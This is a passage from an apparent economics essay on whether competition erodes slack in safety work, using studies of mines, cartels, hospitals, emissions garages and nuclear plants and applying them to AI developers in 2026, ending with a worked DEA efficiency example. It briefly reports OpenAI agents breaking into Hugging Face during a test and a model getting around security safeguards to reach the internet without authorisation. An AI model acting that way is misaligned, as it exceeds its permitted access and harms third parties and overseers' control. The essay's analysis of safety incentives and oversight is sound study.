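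The study's main weakness is that it covers one industry in an extreme crisis. American railways also faced more competition in the 1980s but hardly changed their work rules. Schmitz infers that the added pressure on them was not very great. This fits Leibenstein's inert areas, in which people ignore pressure below some threshold, but the reasoning is circular unless someone measures the pressure separately. Steelmakers are a better comparison. Nobody doubted that some form of American steel industry would survive, and its labour productivity rose by only 63 percent, against 103 percent in American iron ore, even though steelmaking technology improved faster than mining technology.

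Australian mines faced little or no extra pressure from foreign competitors, yet new managers at one of them, Robe River, removed similar restrictive rules and reported large savings.

Some of the early savings in North America were also temporary. When the crisis began, mines cut back on long-term preventive maintenance and on preparing new ground for mining. Schmitz notes that such cuts raise productivity for only a few years, because a mine that survives has to resume the work. He found that the larger gains lasted, but a researcher who looked only at the first two years could have mistaken postponed maintenance for efficiency. An analyst could make the same mistake with an AI developer that stopped maintaining its safety tests.

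### Better firms or fewer weak ones

Broader samples give less dramatic results. In *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996), Stephen Nickell analysed about 670 British companies and found that total factor productivity grew significantly faster where companies had more competitors or where rents, meaning profits above the normal return, were lower. The sample covers far more of an economy than one mining district does, but the design is weaker. Companies were not exposed to competition at random, so something else about their industries could have affected both their productivity and the number of rivals.

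Nickell also acknowledged that competition might work by letting many firms try and keeping only the best. Such selection was important in British manufacturing, where plant closures, openings and shifts in market share accounted for about half of labour productivity growth and 90 percent of total factor productivity growth between 1980 and 1992. Much of this came from companies that closed their own poor plants and opened better ones, so competition may have influenced some of the selection through managers' decisions.

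Concrete plants offer a cleaner test because fresh concrete hardens too quickly to travel far, so economists can compare plants that make nearly the same product in many small local markets. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, used these plants to test whether competition makes plants more productive or removes unproductive ones. If it only removes unproductive plants, the least productive survivors should be more productive in competitive markets, while the best plants should be about the same. If competition improves plants directly, productivity can rise even among plants that were never at risk of closing.

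Backus attributed almost all of the correlation to direct improvement. That supports Leibenstein, but plants may improve for reasons other than harder work. For example, a plant in a busy market may need fewer inputs because it specialises in certain kinds of concrete, even if it never had any slack. The comparison is also mainly between places, which can differ in ways that researchers do not observe.

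*The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) followed markets over time instead. Japanese law allows local concrete producers to form cartels that set common prices and divide up orders. Some of these cartels broke down and later re-formed. The study used cartel records from 34 markets in Hokkaido between 1993 and 2004, and compared plants whose cartel collapsed with plants whose cartel did not.

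After a cartel collapsed, the average plant's productivity rose by 14.3 to 19 percent. Less productive plants and plants with many neighbours gained more, and both groups reduced employment. Almost all of each market's gain came from improvements within plants. These gains are close to what Leibenstein would have predicted, but the formation of a cartel had no detectable effect on productivity. The researchers suggest that a collapse is a sudden shock, while managers relax gradually after a cartel forms because they do not trust it to last. Slack may therefore take longer to build up than to disappear.

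The main difficulty is that cartels tend to collapse when their members expect demand to fall. Imahie and colleagues tried to correct for this by using future demand to predict collapses. The correction works only if future demand affects productivity through the collapse alone, but a plant that expects fewer orders has reason to cut staff whether or not its cartel collapses. Their finding also does not hold for every cartel, since they cite a study of German coal mining in which cartel membership did not affect efficiency.

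Output in these industries is easy to measure, in tons of ore or cubic metres of concrete, so owners and managers could quickly see which changes worked. Safety teams at AI developers have no such measure, so the results are better evidence for Leibenstein's general theory than for its application to safety work.

### Managers sheltered from takeover

A firm that performs badly may lose customers, and it may also be taken over. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study how managers behave when a takeover is less of a threat.

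Each law protected firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. For example, a Delaware company and a California company might each own a factory in New York. Delaware's 1988 law protected only the Delaware company's managers, but both factories faced the same local economy. If the Delaware company's factory then fell behind the other, the law was a plausible cause.

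Protected firms' factories fell by 1.3 percentiles in their industry's ranking of total factor productivity, and by 2.2 percentiles two or more years after the law. Return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points. Wages rose by about 4 percent for white-collar workers and about 1 percent for production workers. The firms closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded from this that managers preferred what Hicks called a quiet life to expanding their firms.

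The productivity effect is small, and later work casts doubt on whether the laws caused it. Many companies could already block a takeover with a "poison pill", which dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by issuing rights to other shareholders. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods to research on these laws and found little evidence of consistent effects. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that a law's effect on takeover protection depends on court decisions, the state's other laws and the firm's existing defences. The takeover evidence therefore supports Leibenstein less strongly than the evidence from mines and concrete does.

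Lenders and large shareholders may also pressure managers. *What Makes Firms Perform Well?* (Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas, 1996) found faster productivity growth at firms with high interest payments relative to their cash flow, and at firms with a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. It also found some evidence that these pressures can substitute for competition. Demanding investors might therefore reduce waste at an AI developer with few rivals, but probably only the waste they could see.

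### Airlines, hospitals and vehicle inspections

None of these studies was designed to test whether cutting waste made anyone less safe. Nancy Rose's 1990 article *Profitability and Product Quality* looked more directly at how profits relate to safety, in 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines that earned lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, and the relationship was strongest among smaller carriers. This fits the view that slack protects safety, since a small airline with little spare money has fewer ways to get through a bad year without postponing maintenance or training.

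Low profits are an imperfect sign of competition, however. A price war can reduce profits, but so can a recession, and bad management can cause both low profits and accidents. After the United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, competition increased and accident rates kept falling. Rose's findings suggest that financial strain can harm safety, but they do not show that competition made flying more dangerous overall.

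English hospitals come closer to a direct test, because the government introduced competition twice under different rules. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public bodies and family doctors, who could negotiate over price. *Competition and Quality*, a 2008 article by Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage, compared hospitals with many potential rivals nearby to hospitals with few, as government policy first encouraged competition and then discouraged it. During the competitive years, hospitals with more rivals had shorter waiting times but higher death rates among heart attack patients. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published hospital death rates until 1999.

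In 2006 the government, which by then set the price of most treatments, gave patients a choice of hospital. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper, compared hospitals in more and less concentrated markets before and after this reform. This time competition appeared to save lives. Heart attack death rates were about 3 percent lower in markets that were 10 percent less concentrated, and costs did not rise.

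These studies support the view that competition harms quality when hospitals can win business by cutting prices and improves it when they cannot. They cannot isolate the effect of price, however, because the two periods differed in other ways. By 2006, people could find more information about hospital quality, and the health service had much more money. In addition, most heart attack patients go wherever the ambulance takes them, so a hospital would not attract many of them by lowering their death rate. Gaynor and colleagues therefore had to treat the death rate as a sign of how well the hospital worked in general.

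Vehicle inspections show that limiting prices does not guarantee quality. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. Price limits left garages fewer honest ways to compete, so some apparently competed by being lenient.

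The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates because they could not observe it directly. They allowed for differences between vehicles, but some of the remaining difference in pass rates could reflect better-maintained cars in competitive areas. Garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which makes the leniency explanation more convincing. Because prices were fixed, hospitals and garages had to compete by offering something else their customers valued. Patients wanted good treatment, but many drivers wanted only to pass the test, even though other people would breathe the exhaust.

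### Nuclear plants after the sale

Nuclear power gives the most encouraging result for competition. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept.

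The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that output at sold plants rose by 10 percentage points, and one might have expected that to cause more safety events. The safety estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

These findings are also disputed. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and found that the reactor sales had a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their points in *Comment*. The better-supported conclusion is that reactors produced more electricity without an obvious decline in routine safety. The evidence that competition improved safety is weaker.

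In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance because shutdowns had become expensive for them. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A day's shutdown then costs the owner $480,000 (1,000 × 24 × $20), and a ten-day shutdown costs $4.8 million. Spending $1 million on maintenance that lowers the chance of a ten-day shutdown by 30 percentage points would prevent $1.44 million in losses on average. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices would have had less reason to spend the money.

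This incentive does not extend to the worst accidents. Suppose that a disaster would cost society $100 billion, that limited liability means the owner would pay only $1 billion of it, and that a precaution costing $1 million a year lowers the annual chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000. The precaution is worth $10 million a year to society but only $100,000 to the owner, so the owner would not take it voluntarily. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Hausman gives limited liability as a reason that nuclear plants always need strict safety regulation. She adds that nobody can directly measure the risk of catastrophe and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. Her explanation also relies, she says, on a regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants.

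### Why measured work can crowd out safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, which shows how rewarding test scores can distort teaching, is one way to explain these results. It also shows when rewarding measured work can help safety.

A simplified version has two tasks. Task A produces something that the employer can measure and reward, such as tons of ore. Task B is hard to measure, so an employee's reward for it may consist only of pride or a clear conscience. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task to get the largest value of:

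reward for A × effort on A + reward for B × effort on B − cost of effort

cost of effort = ½ × (effort on A)² + ½ × (effort on B)² + k × effort on A × effort on B

The number k measures how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both take time from the same day. If k is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when a technician who services a pump to keep a plant running has already done part of the safety check.

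With k at 0.5 or −0.5, the same increase in the reward for task A has opposite effects on task B:

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks, before | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Competing tasks, after | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Complementary tasks, before | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Complementary tasks, after | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

If tasks A and B compete, doubling the effort on A halves the effort on B, but if they are complementary, a stronger reward for A improves both.

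The model does not include competition between firms. Applying it here requires assuming that competition strengthens the reward for whatever brings in business, which seems reasonable but is an inference.

The English hospitals of the 1990s fit the model best. Hospitals won contracts on waiting times and prices, and buyers could not see death rates. Hospitals seem to have improved the results buyers could see at the expense of patient survival. After 2006, hospitals could no longer use savings on a treatment to offer a lower price, so they had less to gain from cutting costs. Patients and their doctors could also judge some aspects of quality. If the work that made a hospital attractive also improved its emergency care, the tasks were complementary. Gaynor and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, but they did not observe how staff divided their effort.

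The multitask model fits the mines in part. They cut preventive maintenance early in the crisis, when its benefits were years away and the need for cheaper ore was immediate. But most of their lasting gains came from removing rules that wasted labour and machine time, which didn't require cutting maintenance in the long run. For the airlines, a shortage of money explains the pattern at least as well as the multitask model does. A carrier that cannot afford new parts may have more accidents even if its managers value safety as much as ever.

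Vehicle inspectors are an imperfect example of people neglecting accuracy because another task takes up too much time. Passing a dirty car may take no more effort than failing it, and the customer wants it to pass. This is closer to the case of Hazel, the invented developer that answers to a public with different priorities. Rewarding inspectors for fast service might make them careless, but the main problem is that drivers can take their business elsewhere.

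The nuclear plants' new owners had stronger reasons to produce electricity, yet safety did not visibly suffer. This result is a counterexample unless production and routine safety are complementary, which is plausible because shutdowns are costly. A faulty valve can both endanger a reactor and stop it from earning money. If so, competition would do less for precautions against disasters that cause few ordinary shutdowns, and might even weaken them, but this cannot be tested with Hausman's data.

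This flexibility is a weakness, because researchers can make the multitask model fit almost any result if they decide afterwards whether two tasks compete. Leibenstein made a similar complaint about the assumption of maximisation. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking beforehand how neglecting the safety task for a few months would affect the rewarded result. Neglect would probably reduce production at a reactor, but it might please customers at a garage.

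### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble the English hospitals of the 1990s in their work to prevent rare disasters, because customers can hardly see whether a developer has neglected that work. They are more like the reactor owners when it comes to failures that customers notice, such as leaked data. If these comparisons hold, competition could make the same developer more careful about leaks and less careful about disasters. A researcher who combined all safety work into one score would miss this difference.

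The differences between AI developers and the industries that economists have studied mostly make harm harder to detect:

| Condition | Other industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular counts of accidents or harm | Reactors report safety events, and hospitals record deaths | No long series of comparable counts |
| Number of comparable producers | Dozens of reactors, thousands of garages | A handful at the frontier |
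| Permission to operate | Reactors need a licence, and a regulator can close them | Generally no comparable licensing |
| Control over price | Fixed in some hospital and inspection markets | Mostly set by the companies |

The small number of AI developers makes it hard to measure statistically whether competition improves safety. Suppose that 100 reactors each have an average of one minor safety event a year and that half of them change owners. Over five years, we would expect 250 events in each half. If the new owners reduce events by a fifth, their half has 200, and the gap of 50 is more than twice the 21 or so that chance typically produces. Now suppose that six AI developers have events at the same rate, and that three of them come under stronger competition and also reduce their events by a fifth. Over five years, the expected counts are 15 and 12. Chance alone typically produces a gap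 of about 5, so nobody could tell whether competition had helped. The comparison would be hopeless for disasters that might happen once in decades.

Licensing could improve safety even before a plant starts running. Among American reactors, a 1 percent longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events later. The reviews may have made the plants safer, or the plants with longer reviews may have differed in other ways that the researchers could not measure. The threat of closure matters more, because it means a safety failure can cost the operator income. An AI developer that faces no similar threat has less reason to guard against rare dangers than a nuclear operator has to avoid an expensive shutdown.

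Outside testing may not fill this gap if developers choose their testers. A developer that can take its model to a more lenient evaluator is like a driver looking for a lenient garage, and evaluators may compete by asking fewer difficult questions. Bennett and colleagues' findings suggest that adding evaluators could make testing more lenient unless someone other than the developer assigns them or checks their work.

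## How much pressure AI developers face, and from where

AI developers seem to face too much competition to enjoy the "quiet life" that Hicks attributed to monopolists. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and none could count on staying ahead for long. Their safety work may still be sheltered from competition, so the table gives a rough judgement of what a developer stands to lose from weak capability and from weak safety.

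| Source of pressure | Loss from weak capability | Loss from weak safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Large | Moderate for failures they notice, small for rare disasters |
| Rival models | Large | Small |
| Capital | Large | Uncertain |
| Staff | Moderate | Moderate |
| Takeover | Very small at Anthropic | Very small at Anthropic |
| Law | None | Small so far |
| Liability | None | Possibly large, if someone can prove who caused the harm |

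Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public.

### Customers and rival models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months usually separate the American AI developers, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Models that anyone can download trail the best closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A customer who is unhappy with one developer's model can therefore usually find a close substitute.

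Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers respond quickly to how its models compare with competitors'. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which implies growth of 147 percent from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Growth then slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. The slowdown alone is weak evidence, since fast growth rarely lasts and Mowshowitz also mentions seasonal effects and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data.

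According to Mowshowitz's reading of its investor prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He found no similar willingness to slow down alone. Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but wanted other limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry.

A large customer can also punish a developer for being cautious. The US military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused those terms, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic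 expects that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). People who define safety narrowly may not count Anthropic's restrictions as safety measures.

### Investors and the cost of computing

Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to Tully, or $131 billion according to Mowshowitz. On 19 November it completed an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. A company with this much money could apparently afford a lot of waste.

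However, much of the money is already committed. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing, and Anthropic must pay 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it needs the capacity. These payments are 3.6 times its cash before the share sale, and would still be more than twice its cash if it had kept all $81 billion. Lewis's objection to treating cash as slack therefore applies here.

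The contracts might even work like the heavy interest payments that Dryden and colleagues linked to faster productivity growth, because a developer has to keep winning customers to pay its computing bills. That gives it a reason to improve its models and cut visible costs, but little reason to improve the quality of work that customers can't see.

It is harder to tell how investors treat safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. Yet on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model for safety reasons, its shares closed 15.9 percent higher.

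One day's trading cannot show that investors value safety. The shares had risen only about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Some investors may have bought because of the rumours, or because they thought only a company with a comfortable lead would choose to wait. The rise does count against the claim that investors always punish a delay.

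### Staff who can leave

Skilled researchers can choose between employers, and some of these researchers care about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, almost without fail. He calls this a "Race to the Top", although he also considers a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

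The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story. The mechanism also works best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing safety research. They can hardly tell whether a developer's monitoring team is well run.

Existing employees know more, and some have left. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the share sale. On the day its shares started trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Resignations put pressure on a developer, but they may also make its safety work less efficient. In Leibenstein's theory, people's own standards keep their effort up when outside pressure is weak, and people who resign on principle probably have some of the highest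 standards.

Managers can also ignore employees who stay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Managers whom nobody can easily replace

Anthropic has largely removed the threat of a takeover. Under the structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so a buyer who acquired every other voting share still could not outvote it on those matters.

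The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors, so the founders' special share does not let them choose most of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Either way, outside shareholders have little power. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic told them they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

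Managers protected from dismissal in this way can delay a model even if shareholders object, but they can also tolerate a badly run safety department for years. The studies of American takeover laws give only weak evidence that protected managers become less productive, so Anthropic's structure makes slack possible without making it likely.

Competition for customers would not necessarily remove such slack, because waste in safety work is small compared with a developer's other costs. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's finances spends $1 billion a year on safety and, like Alder, is 70 percent efficient, so it wastes $300 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If 30 percent of that were wasted, the loss would be about $12 billion, or 40 times as much. Managers under pressure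 would sensibly look for savings in computing first.

Anthropic tells investors how much revenue it gets for each dollar of computing cost, which rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Investors will notice if this figure falls, but they have no similar figure for safety work. Anthropic's operations and investments brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so an unnoticed loss of $300 million would not have forced it to cut anything.

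### Rules without penalties

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that developers of frontier models should set up:

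1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

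The second and third layers are well suited to finding unused safety capacity because an audit, unlike a spending target, tests whether the controls work. If the auditor found that Alder's monitoring missed half of the failures it should catch, the board would learn of a weakness that it could not see in Alder's budget.

However, the accord adds no regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only a start, and according to its text, the measures might one day become law. Until then, an audit can inform the board, but nobody outside the company can make the board respond. If developers also choose their own auditors, they may favour lenient ones, as drivers seem to do with garages.

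State law goes somewhat further. California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in 2026. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, considers it far weaker than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53.

Developers also try to influence the rules they will face. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to change the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Political pressure can work against safety too. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring it "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

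### The threat of a lawsuit

Liability is the only source of pressure that could make weak safety very expensive without also making weak capability expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

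The suit's effect on other developers will depend on whether they expect courts to hold them responsible. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm by two percentage points, which saves society $20 million on average. If courts would make the developer pay in only one case out of four, the precaution would save the developer $5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Such a developer would take the precaution if it expected to pay in more than half of cases.

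The Hugging Face case was relatively easy to trace because the victim was an identifiable company and investigators could study what the agents had done. A court would find it much harder to show that a fraud or a biological attack happened because a developer tested its model badly two years earlier. Liability is therefore likely to improve work that prevents visible incidents more than work on slow or diffuse harms.

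Limited liability is a smaller problem here than for the invented reactor owner. In September, OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so its shareholders could lose far more than that owner's $1 billion. Limited liability is still a problem for the worst cases. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

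### What developers did under pressure

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to halt development if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with nonbinding plans. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

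Critics replied that this reasoning lets every company keep racing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls the unregulated contest for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and points out that Anthropic was winning it. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Its statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

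If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, the decision is good evidence that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, as race models predict. A promise to stop concerns how fast a developer moves, not how well its safety staff work, so the decision is not evidence of waste. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that month, so commercial rivals were not the only source of pressure.

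Developers later slowed down despite this pressure. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also postponed the company's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

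Anthropic followed on 30 November, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, six weeks would use up half of its lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the earlier pace.

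The delay supports the view that slack can protect safety. Anthropic was able to wait because it had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier and its founders could not easily lose control. A developer with little cash and impatient shareholders might not have waited. But critics thought the company could do much more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

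Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. He presents the shorter wait as a small first step, so the difference may partly reflect caution about an untested rule. It may also roughly indicate how much longer a developer would be willing to wait if its rivals had to do the same.

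During the autumn, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others. These transfers increased its safety inputs, but they do not show whether existing safety staff were fully used or how much the newcomers will achieve in an unfamiliar job.

### Where slack could survive

The best argument against the view that safety faces weak pressure is that businesses pay for reliable products. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each paid it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is both unreliable and unsafe, so preventing such failures protects the developer's revenue. In the multitask model, reliability and this part of safety are complements.

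Customers act on some of these concerns. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen restricted their use of Anthropic's products over fears about data, according to a headline that The Information ran alongside Weinberg's *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* says business buyers are turning their attention to reliability and security. But in the firm's own survey of 820 decision-makers, the leading measures of success were higher productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent), which gives less reason to think buyers will press developers on reliability and security.

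Reliability is also only part of safety. A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital may work perfectly for every paying customer, and the hospital, which isn't a customer, can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a contract. The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis that developers face weak pressure to prevent rare disasters and harm to outsiders, but not that they face weak pressure to prevent failures that affect their own customers.

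Even where pressure on safety is weak, strong pressure on capability limits the forms that waste can take. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on computing. If a safety team left its computers idle, product teams would soon ask for them, and an engineer with nothing to do could help to build models. Less obvious waste could last much longer. A busy team might spend months repeating another team's checks, or keep using a test that newer models have learned to recognise, without the developer losing any customers.

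## How economists estimate an efficiency frontier

An analyst could look for waste in busy safety teams by comparing how much several developers produce with similar resources. Economists usually start from the measure of technical efficiency that Michael Farrell devised in 1957 and applied to data on American agriculture.

Analysts write this score as θ (theta), the smallest number by which a producer could multiply all its inputs and still produce as much as before. Because every input shrinks in the same proportion, the analyst doesn't need prices to combine different inputs, such as hectares and tractors, into one total.

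According to Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, Farrell's influence grew slowly until the 1970s, when management scientists refined his mathematical programming and economists extended his work with statistical regression. The programming became data envelopment analysis (DEA), and the regression work became stochastic frontier analysis (SFA). Analysts now use such methods to warn of business failures and to compare national health systems. Sickles, Song and Zelenyuk (2018) add in *Econometric Analysis of Productivity* that many regulatory decisions in Europe and elsewhere require them.

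### Five developers and a linear program

In 1978 Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes wrote Farrell's measure as a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve easily. For each producer, the analyst has to minimise θ subject to three conditions:

- Σλj xj ≤ θx0
- Σλj yj ≥ y0
- λj ≥ 0 for every producer j

Here x0 and y0 are the input and output of the producer under evaluation, and xj and yj are those of producer j. The weights λj (lambda) combine the observed producers into an imaginary rival. A weight of 0.5 on one producer adds half of that producer's input and output to the rival's totals. Σ means summing over all the producers. The rival must make at least as much as the producer under evaluation while using at most θ times as much input. If there are several inputs or outputs, each has its own condition.

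Suppose five developers, A to E, report how many safety staff they employ and how many validated flaws they fixed in a year. A flaw is validated if an independent checker confirmed it was real. The table gives the developers' scores under three sets of assumptions.

| Developer | Safety staff | Flaws fixed | Flaws per person | Constant returns | Variable returns | Real rivals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
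| A | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The three conditions above assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the staff doubles the number of flaws fixed. C fixes the most flaws per person, so the best imaginary rival is always a larger or smaller copy of C. Matching A's 50 flaws takes 50 ÷ 30 = 1.67 copies of C, with 1.67 × 40 = 67 staff. A employs 100 people, so its score is 0.67. The other scores follow in the same way:

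- B needs 1.6 copies of C, with 64 staff, and 64 ÷ 80 = 0.80.
- D needs 3 copies, with 120 staff, and 120 ÷ 200 = 0.60.
- E needs a third of a copy, with 13.3 staff, and 13.3 ÷ 20 = 0.67.

Constant returns are a doubtful assumption for finding flaws. Suppose all five developers tested the same model, which had 100 flaws, and C's team found 30. Five independent teams like C's would together miss about 17 percent of the flaws (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17) and find 83. D employed as many people as those five teams and fixed 90, so it did better than they would have, even though C has the highest score in the table and D has the lowest.

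To allow for variable returns to scale, the analyst adds the condition Σλj = 1. The rival must then be a weighted average of real developers, so the program can no longer scale up C on its own. The best average for A has a weight of 0.952 on B and 0.048 on D. It fixes 0.952 × 48 + 0.048 × 90 = 50 flaws with 0.952 × 80 + 0.048 × 200 = 85.7 staff, so A's score is 0.86. If the analyst instead holds A's staff constant, the best average fixes 55 flaws, and A scores 50 ÷ 55, or 0.91.

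The other four developers all score 1, but D's and E's scores don't show that they are efficient. D fixed the most flaws (90) and E has the fewest staff, so no average of the other developers can match D's output or E's low staffing. With one input and one output, the producer with the most output and the producer with the least input always score 1 under variable returns, however badly they are run.

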